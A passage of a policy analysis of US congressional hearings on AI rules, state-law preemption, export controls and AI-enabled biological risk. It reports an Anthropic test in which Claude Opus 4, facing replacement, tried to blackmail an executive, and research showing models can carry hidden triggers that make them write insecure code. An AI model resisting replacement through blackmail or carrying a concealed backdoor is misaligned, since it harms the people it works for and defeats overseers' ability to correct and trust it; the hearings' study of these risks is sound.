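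The best industry argument for federal legislation came in Smith's exchange with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Smith reminded him that the United States had never passed a national privacy law while Europe had passed two, and that most American companies of any size now follow the European rules at home. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said. Smith favored a lightweight law of the kind Cruz wanted, but by his reasoning, having no federal law also hurts American competitiveness, because other governments then write the rules that American companies follow.

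Misuse and loss of control hardly came up. Smith briefly mentioned biological weapons near the end, in an answer about exports. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about the singularity, the idea that AI might begin to improve itself very rapidly, and Altman recommended "humility and some caution". The hearing covered electricity supply in some detail but included very little about the dangers Amodei had described in 2023.

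### Smith and Su on export rules

Cruz and Cantwell had both opposed one regulation, the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips companies could ship to most countries. The Biden administration had issued it in January 2025, and Trump was about to rescind it.

Smith thought the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race. About 18 percent of people live in China and 4 percent in the United States, he said, which leaves 78 percent to win over. He compared AI with telecommunications, where the Chinese company Huawei sold subsidized equipment across the developing world and became very hard to displace. With the caps, the United States had told some 120 countries, among them Poland, India and Israel, that they could not count on American supplies.

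Smith wanted to drop the caps and keep the security conditions. A trusted company would have to run each foreign data center, protect it from intruders, stop chips from being diverted to China and keep the Chinese military from using the center. He also wanted precautions against anyone using a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon. No federal law required developers in the United States to take such precautions.

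Su asked for rules that were simple to follow and enforce. She said that allies who could not get American chips would buy alternatives, which might be worse today but would improve with use. She accepted that national security required some restrictions but warned that China was catching up despite them, because engineers can get a lot done without the best chips.

Su and Smith both had a commercial interest, since AMD sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the data centers. Their argument also makes it harder to cite China as a reason for any one policy. Amodei had wanted tight control of the supply chain to allow time for safety rules at home. Smith and Su also wanted to keep chips from China, but they feared that limiting sales to other countries would help China.

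### Fifty sets of rules and strict rules

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said America's lead over China was down to about six months and asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do. He said he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. He asked for "one Federal framework that is light touch", and no other witness disagreed.

His answer combined the claim that 50 sets of rules are burdensome because they differ with the claim that strict rules are burdensome whoever writes them. A single national law would solve the first problem even if it were stricter than anything a state had passed. The second claim is a reason for lighter rules, but it applies equally to state and federal laws.

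In a written answer, Smith argued for a comprehensive national law. He cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. He also said that stronger privacy protection would help innovation, and cited international research which found that global output would rise by 1.77 percent if all countries adopted privacy safeguards. The $1 trillion estimate covers a full set of state privacy laws, so it is weak evidence of what a few state laws on frontier AI would cost.

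Europe is also poor evidence against a patchwork of state laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce defended a halt to state laws by saying that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Heather was citing Europe as a model of uniformity, while Cruz cited it as a warning about strict rules. Intrator did complain that each European country had its own rules. But the more uniform European law is, the less any European weakness can show about the harm of having 50 state regimes.

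Concern about state laws had some basis. The Markup (2025) reported that legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills that year, using a count by a group that favors regulation. But most bills die, and no state yet had a safety law for frontier models, so for their developers a patchwork of state laws was still a prediction in May 2025. Cruz's example was a California bill, SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

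The witnesses gave less evidence on strictness. In their answers to senators, none of them gave a figure for the cost of testing a model before release. When Tim Sheehy of Montana asked each for about five words on what they needed from government, they asked for electricians, AI education, easier construction and sensible policy. The most precise example of a damaging rule concerned federal wetlands permits. Smith said that Microsoft often waited 18 to 24 months for one, but usually got its local and state permits for a data center in six to nine months.

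### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. Su and Intrator also wanted a single federal approach. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", which suggests he expected it to do some reviewing.

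Three days later, Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft that went further. IAPP reported that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists narrow exceptions to the ban, including for laws that apply generally and for measures that promote innovation. The committee approved the draft 30 to 24 along party lines, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the country needed to resolve the patchwork of state laws.

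The draft contained no federal AI rules to replace state ones. If differing state rules are the problem, the remedy is a common rule, but this measure would have left most of the field without one. Supporters could answer that Congress needed time to write one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the House task force on AI, said the purpose was to let small companies succeed, and criticized state legislatures for getting ahead of Congress.

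Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in opposition. They called it "irresponsible" to stop the states while Congress failed to act, according to StateScoop, which quoted the letter. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) dates the letter to May 16. Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, also objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. So did parents who blamed online products for their children's deaths. One parent, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her son to kill himself.

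Cruz's June version in the Senate would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, instead of banning such regulation directly. Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the later text would only have kept those states from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell maintained that it still put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans worried about the broadband grants, and others thought their own states had good AI laws.

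Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was in the second group. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. In the last days of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes the deal, which cut the period to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists. Critics said it would still have applied to any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. That night she joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

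The Senate adopted the amendment to remove the moratorium after four in the morning on July 1, by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it. The bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Hours earlier the provision had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Once she withdrew, his supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail. The debate was also mainly about children, musicians, robocalls and the rights of states. The vote shows that senators would not block state AI laws without offering something in return, but it leaves unclear how many of them rejected the competition argument or would have voted for a safety law on frontier models.

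### The executive order of December 2025

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with a broader framework. It included faster permits, more federal data for training, and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Roll Call (2025) noted that he did not say what a federal standard to override state laws would contain. By November Trump was pressing Congress for a new block on state laws, and 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

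Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that California had passed a law requiring major developers to explain, from 2026, how they planned to limit catastrophic risks. A general ban on state AI laws would have covered this law too, so it would now have had a greater effect on frontier AI.

Congress did not pass a ban, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order. Its text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with American leadership in AI. The order directed officials to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful answers, and it restricted some federal funds, including broadband money, for states that did not comply with national policy (summarized in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for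 Artificial Intelligence*). It also directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The order gave the administration ways to put pressure on states, including the link to broadband money that the Senate had removed in July. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, and Trump still needed Congress to preempt them. The order therefore called for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the standard would protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and keep communities safe. Keeping communities safe could include frontier safety, but it does not commit anyone to testing a model.

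### Kratsios before the House

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the order before a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026. He said a patchwork of state laws favors "the deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies", according to Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. He had made the same argument at Cruz's hearing in September.

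The point about compliance costs is reasonable. A company needs lawyers to follow 50 laws whether it has 20 employees or 200,000, so the burden is heaviest for small companies. Large companies can dislike the patchwork too, as Altman and Smith did, because it also costs them money. But the argument applies better to laws on hiring or lending software, which many small firms sell, than to frontier-model laws, whose thresholds most small companies never reach.

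Kratsios also said the administration would "push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere, and defend American companies from stifling foreign rules. This position closes off one answer to the competition argument, an agreement that binds both the United States and China. If American rules are a handicap because China does not share them, such an agreement would reduce the handicap. It might prove impossible to reach or verify, but a government that opposes global rules in principle will not try to negotiate one.

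Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, challenged the administration's claim to be defending free markets. She compared its financial stakes in companies such as Intel to the practice of the Chinese Communist Party. She then asked whether federal agencies were still paying for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had been generating sexual images, reportedly including some of children. Kratsios said he was not personally involved in that purchase. He would not say whether he had recently discussed the matter with Trump or the Justice Department.

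Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the administration's budget cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programs, which would hinder its AI work. This objection bears on the case for federal rules because replacing state standards with federal ones requires federal staff who can develop them. Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, praised CAISI, which is part of NIST, and planned to write it into law.

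### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which asked for light national rules and for preemption of state AI laws. The framework partly met the objection that had defeated the moratorium, because national rules would now replace the state laws. Whether they would be an adequate replacement depended on what they required. Congress could have ended the patchwork of state laws just as well by adopting California's requirements nationwide, so the case for lighter rules had to rest on the burden of strict ones. The witnesses of May 2025 had offered little evidence of that burden beyond Europe's example and the delays to OpenAI's launches there.

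## The House China committee hearing of June 2025: competition as a reason for rules

On June 25, 2025, six days before the Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, two of three witnesses at a hearing of the House select committee on China said that the rivalry with China was a reason to test powerful AI systems. The hearing was called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, opened it by describing a new Cold War. All three witnesses wanted the United States to stay ahead. They were Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank.

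### What winning meant to each witness

Mahnken's view was close to the one Cruz had put forward in May. He saw a contest that would shape the global political order for decades, and winning meant holding an advantage for as long as the contest lasted. He said the United States could fail either by slowing down out of fear until China overtook it or by carelessly letting China go on taking American data and inventions (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025, official transcript).

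He expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to tighten its control over society. He said the Chinese military treats war as a science and would want AI to find the best plan for its commanders. He was most afraid that the commanders would trust that plan and start a war they could not win.

Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, accepted that government should regulate new technology "where necessary", but he proposed no safety rule for AI. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him what Congress might get badly wrong, Mahnken said first that it could let the free market rule, then that it could overregulate. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the first answer as a warning against failing to regulate at all. But Mahnken had explained that answer with Lenin's line about capitalists selling communists the noose to hang them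 with, so he was probably thinking of sales to China rather than unsafe models.

Beall said the country was in two races. The first is with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to dominate it through deregulation and faster adoption. The second is toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described this race as "humanity against time" in his speech and, more bluntly, as one that "cannot be won – only survived" in his written statement (Beall, 2025). He warned that in hostile hands or without guardrails, superintelligent systems could destroy power grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world.

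Clark called winning necessary but not sufficient. He thought democracies had to build powerful AI first, because systems built under an authoritarian government would inevitably carry its values, and then had to make their own systems safe. He believed developers could build the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Why rivalry led to a case for testing

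At Cruz's hearing, discussion of rules had mostly focused on how they would slow American companies. At the House hearing, Clark and Beall added that misuse or loss of control could do great harm no matter who built the system, so an American lead would not be enough to keep the country safe.

Clark's main example was an experiment in which Anthropic had its most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in ordinary use.

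When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that carry out AI research, Clark returned to the blackmail result. He said nobody would want a model that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor, so the country had to solve the safety problems of automated research "or else, you will lose the race". This is a good reason to count safety as part of competitiveness, since an army or a laboratory gains little from a system it cannot rely on. It is a weaker reason for a law, because a developer that would lose the race through unreliable models already has a motive to fix them. The case for a law is stronger where most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, as in an epidemic.

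Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can hide a trigger in a model, such as a phrase that makes it start writing insecure code. An Anthropic team would need about a month to check an outside model for this. Few businesses could do that for every model they use, so it would make sense for a government office to do the work once for everyone.

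Clark wanted CAISI to test foreign models as well as American ones, and he gave the committee Anthropic's results for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) placed R1 about six months behind the American frontier. Anthropic had asked the model 24 expert questions about biological weapons that specialists rated as concerning. The May 2025 version of R1 refused to answer four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

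Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat, later wrote that Claude consistently refused such requests, but it had refused only about half of them. R1 was also much less capable than Claude: on tests of designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told Stevens that the R1 models did not have abilities that would create materially new security risks. The American model would therefore have been the more dangerous of the two in mid-2025 if its safeguards had failed, which is a reason to test American models at least as closely as Chinese ones.

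Beall asked for a classified federal program to measure two risks, loss of control and the use of models as weapons. He wanted government testers involved before any system could build its own successors. He also asked how capable a model could become before it was too dangerous to publish openly, because Chinese developers can download an American open-weight model and improve it with the chips they already have. A limit on open release would keep a dangerous model from both criminals and Chinese competitors. But foreign governments and companies that want open models might then turn to Chinese ones.

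Clark also thought testing would help exports. He told Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, that if government and industry developed safety standards together, foreign buyers would trust American technology and choose it. Cantwell had made a similar case for technical standards in May.

### Johnson's question about safety and speed

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably frightened many members, and he concluded that the United States had to win. Warnings about superintelligence can therefore strengthen the case for speed as easily as the case for caution, if the listener thinks the worst outcome is that China builds it first.

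Johnson told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right might slow the country down. Clark replied that carmakers had enlarged their market by competing on airbags and seat belts, and that the same would happen with AI. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here," he said. Johnson wanted to believe him, but pointed out that resources were scarce. He then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, and Mahnken said, "Absolutely." Mahnken also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, although Toner had told senators in 2024 that Beijing already regulated its AI companies heavily.

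The comparison with cars does little to support Clark's argument. Federal rules have required seat belts in new American cars since 1968, so their spread does not show what companies do when left to choose. A seat belt also protects the person who buys the car, while a chatbot's user gains little when it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen. Stevens noted in her written questions that DeepSeek's systems led app store charts despite their weak safeguards.

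Clark's better evidence was his own company's record. Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let NIST test its models before release, and it had still released some of the most capable models in the world. But under the agreement, Anthropic still decided whether and when to release its models. Its record therefore shows that voluntary testing is a small burden on a leading company, but not what would happen if a failed test could block a release.

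Clark was more cautious when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should need mandatory checks by a third party. He said the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Johnson that there was no tradeoff. He thought it was too early for a requirement. He wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year, but testing was still voluntary a year later.

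The hearing therefore gave members good reason to think that some rules would do little harm to American competitiveness, and that a few, such as those against theft, would directly protect the country's lead. No witness showed that a rule delaying a release would help the country compete. Beall came closest to addressing the problem of delay when he said the race depended on America's speed relative to China's, so the country could keep its lead by slowing China down. Amodei had offered much the same answer in 2023. Both answers depend on effective export controls.

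Beall and Clark also argued that modest rules now could prevent severe ones later. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked them about the moratorium, Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but that the public wanted guardrails and that ideally Congress would combine federal rules with preemption. He suggested that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy had led to an accident and then to overregulation, which left the country short of power for data centers. He presumably meant the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but American reactors had needed a federal license long before that, so early regulation did not prevent the accident or the reaction to it.

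Clark feared that an AI accident would bring "extreme overregulation" if Congress had not already set rules. He wanted a federal framework that required developers to be open about their safety practices. He told Moulton that the country should keep the option of acting through the states until there was one.

### Which members raised loss of control

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to show what he meant by a rogue AI army. He said developers should release no system, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe". He was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He also said China was making "an all-out push" to dominate AGI. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told the same committee that achieving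 AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

Two Republicans, Dunn and Moran, also took up the subject. Dunn found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies research such behavior and publish what they find, but Dunn was not sure he felt "a lot better". Moran began by saying that American innovators would win if government got out of their way, but by the end of his questions he agreed with Beall that AI systems able to build their own successors were a critical red line.

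Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems in a way that affected the whole world, even if the United States managed its own well. If so, neither an American lead nor American rules would be enough. She ran out of time and requested written answers. Clark's answers of September 2025 address questions from Moulton and Stevens but not hers.

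Other members focused on competition with China. Moolenaar asked about chip smuggling, and Ashley Hinson of Iowa asked about Chinese copying of American models. Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, used the same comparison and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He asked Clark about energy and chips, but not about whether that country could control the superintelligence it had built.

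*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, reports that the analyst Peter Wildeford thought no earlier discussion in Congress had taken artificial general intelligence so seriously. That is generous to a 100-minute hearing, since Blumenthal's subcommittee had already heard from Russell, Bengio and Saunders about the same dangers. But this time the subject came up in a committee whose purpose is to compete with China.

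### The call for talks with Beijing

Beall proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and he wanted any agreement to be verifiable. Moulton had a broader agreement in mind, like the Geneva Conventions, because American rules would not limit what an adversary did with AI in war. Mahnken thought the world was very far from such an agreement and advised working with allies first.

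Earlier talks partly supported his caution. American officials had met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Participants told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side dismissed the worry about runaway systems as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

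Interest revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the U.S. and Chinese governments. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on November 19 that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

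A US-China channel for AI incidents may require new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed such a requirement.

### The April 2026 roundtable

On April 16, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees discussed the same conflict at their roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". None of the seven guests worked for a frontier developer, but many members were openly worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican and former software engineer, opened with the competition argument. He said government red tape does not make AI safer and only slows American companies "while our adversaries sprint ahead unchecked" (House Oversight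 Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

Crane, who is from Burlison's party, asked about engineering "our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who heads the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to AP. He still wanted serious federal funding for safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

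Atkinson (2026), in *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, also noted that 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expected more benefits than drawbacks. If distrust slows adoption, rules that earn public trust could help the United States compete. But Atkinson linked the distrust to fear of losing jobs, and a rule on biological weapons or loss of control would do little to calm that fear.

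John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model's moral standards might stop American forces from taking lethal action. Some safeguards do hinder military users, and Clark's written testimony of 2025 had listed as an advantage that Anthropic's models for intelligence agencies refuse less often when handling classified material.

Beall warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on key national security concerns. AP did not list the measures he meant, but in 2025 his two most urgent requests had been to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips through cloud services and to deal with the open release of dangerous models. Both would restrict China's access to AI technology, so they fit his warning better than a general safety rule would.

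Frost thought AI could cure diseases and help the economy. But he doubted that Congress would act, so he pictured a crisis in ten years, which he said would be bad for the industry as well as for working families.

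## The House hearings on AI and biological weapons, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Amodei forecast that AI models could supply the missing expertise for a biological attack within two to three years. Two House subcommittees held hearings on the question as that period was ending. On December 17, 2025, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee chaired by John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, held "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". On September 16, 2026, a Science subcommittee chaired by Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, held "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The most widely supported proposal around both hearings would apply to companies that sell DNA rather than companies that train AI.

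### How AI could help an attacker

Libraries and websites already hold a great deal about dangerous diseases, so a model that only repeats it adds little danger. The added danger depends on how much further a person can get with the model than without it, a difference that researchers call uplift. The main worry is people with little training, because they far outnumber experts. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation in support of a bill, estimates that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses and warns that AI could increase the number dramatically. That figure is hard to check, but it explains why a little help to many people could matter.

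Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the most detailed account of the risk at the December hearing. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) distinguished general chatbots from biological AI models. A chatbot learns mainly from human writing and can explain, plan and troubleshoot, so it could enable more people to carry out an attack. A biological model learns from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. Scientists use it to design new proteins or predict how a virus will evolve, but an attacker could use it to make the worst possible attack worse.

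The latest chatbots refuse many questions about biological weapons, but developers of biological models often release them without even a basic safety assessment, which Pannu said would be unacceptable elsewhere in the life sciences. Biological models were built for experts, but AI agents that write code and run other software are making them easier for non-experts to use.

### What the tests and trials found

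Much of Pannu's evidence came from tests of AI models. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions written by specialists about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 percent right. Pannu also cited ABC-Bench, on which the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as operating laboratory robots. On BixBench, a test of computer-based biology, AI agents were still far from able to work independently.

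Some of this evidence is now out of date. Pannu told the subcommittee that models had not yet overtaken human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) has since reported a score of 74.2 percent for a model using tools. Still, a high score on any written test does not show whether a novice could put the answers into practice in a lab.

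Better evidence comes from trials that compare people with and without AI, and two from February 2026 support different conclusions. The research group Active Site ran the more realistic one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of tasks in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with almost 7 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences.

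That result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but only four or five people in each group finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested work done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI models outperformed them on three. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

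The two results are compatible if AI helps people understand and plan much more than it helps them handle equipment and living material. In that case, the need for laboratory skill still protects the public, although neither trial tested the much stronger models of late 2026.

Developers also run their own assessments. In a small trial that Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. A company has reasons to play down a product's danger and perhaps also to advertise its power, so outside checks matter. Developers can share their results with CAISI, but Pannu noted that no federal law requires them to.

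The evidence on biological models consists mostly of laboratory demonstrations. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the model's developers had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from its training data. Pannu called the experiment an important proof of concept for pathogen design. Designing a virus that infects people would be a harder problem.

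Some scientists doubt that chatbots add much to the risk of biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) quotes Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing, as saying, "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." It adds that someone still has to make and test any AI design to find out whether it works. Doudna's objection applies more to new pathogens than to known ones, since copying a known pathogen requires no new idea.

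Even supporters of new rules concede that the evidence is incomplete. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which scientists, AI researchers and DNA companies signed in 2026, calls the evidence on current threats "genuinely mixed" but says the trend is hard to dispute. That is a fair reading, because the trials show that a chatbot can remove some of the obstacles a novice faces in making a weapon, but not that it can guide the novice through the whole process.

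### What Pannu asked for in December 2025

Pannu made five recommendations to Congress:

- Give CAISI the authority to define which few biological models pose risks to society, and have it revise the definition at least every six months.
- Fund CAISI to test chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots for both benefits and risks.
- Have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy write a framework for controlling access to the most sensitive biological data.
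- Make sure that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is revising its laboratory safety rules, covers organisms that AI has designed.
- Pass a law on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

Her plan for biological models came closest to regulating AI itself. CAISI would develop ways to test them before release, and even before development, and the results would determine what precautions a developer had to take. If a future model could reliably design working viruses, for example, the developer might have to keep its code and parameters private. She wanted most biological models left alone. A model that designs a harmless virus to carry gene therapy might also design one that escapes vaccines, so a broad rule would also cover a lot of medical research.

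She argued that clear standards would help innovation because researchers could pursue ambitious work without fear of accidentally causing harm. That is plausible, but she offered no measurements to support it. She also acknowledged that researchers do not yet agree on which abilities are dangerous or how to test for them, and a regulator would struggle to write a narrow rule without that agreement. Mount (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, reports that experts at a June 2025 roundtable also found bottlenecks in identifying threats involving both AI and biology.

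Data controls would take effect earlier, before anyone trains a model. Pannu and her colleagues had proposed five security levels for biological data. Most data would stay open, while approved researchers would study the most sensitive data in secure computing systems. She wanted to restrict a small body of new data, such as detailed records linking a pandemic virus's genes to its behavior. Once people can download such a dataset anonymously, nobody can get it back. Scientists already accept similar limits on medical records.

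American data controls would keep a Chinese laboratory from using American data for free, though it could still collect its own. They therefore fit concern about China better than most safety rules do. In September 2026 Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect systems holding genetic data as critical infrastructure, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bill deals with security against malicious actors, while Pannu also wanted to limit which data developers could use for training.

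### How members responded

Joyce began by praising faster drug discovery and better protein modeling, then said the government had to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said the panel had talked a lot about "all sorts of scary things" and asked how AI could help, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

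Matthew McKnight, who ran the biosecurity business of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, answered that the kinds of tools that design proteins could also interpret samples and work out what an unfamiliar DNA sequence does. When Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked him about early warning signs of misuse, he described collecting samples at places such as airports, reading their DNA and using software to judge whether someone had engineered an organism. Better detection would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks and puts no burden on AI developers. But it works only after a pathogen has appeared, and McKnight's company had a commercial interest in recommending it.

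Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked which parts of a May 2025 presidential order were most likely to stop biological threats. Pannu pointed to its call for a law requiring DNA screening nationwide. The committee's Republican majority publicized no exchanges about limits on AI models, though its selection is only a rough guide to what members cared about.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, criticized the choice of subject in his opening statement (Pallone, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). He said he had "very real concerns" about AI and biological weapons but could not understand why Republicans would examine "hypothetical future threats" while measles was spreading in at least 13 states. He accused the administration of weakening vaccine policy and canceling research on viruses and pandemic prevention. He also said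 Trump's order against state AI laws, then six days old, would increase biological risks.

Pallone's complaint has some merit as biosecurity policy, because a country that detects outbreaks early and vaccinates quickly will also suffer less from an engineered disease. But better public health is no reason to neglect safeguards for AI models, and he proposed none in the statement. His priorities matter more now that he is in line to chair the committee in January 2027.

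### Screening DNA orders

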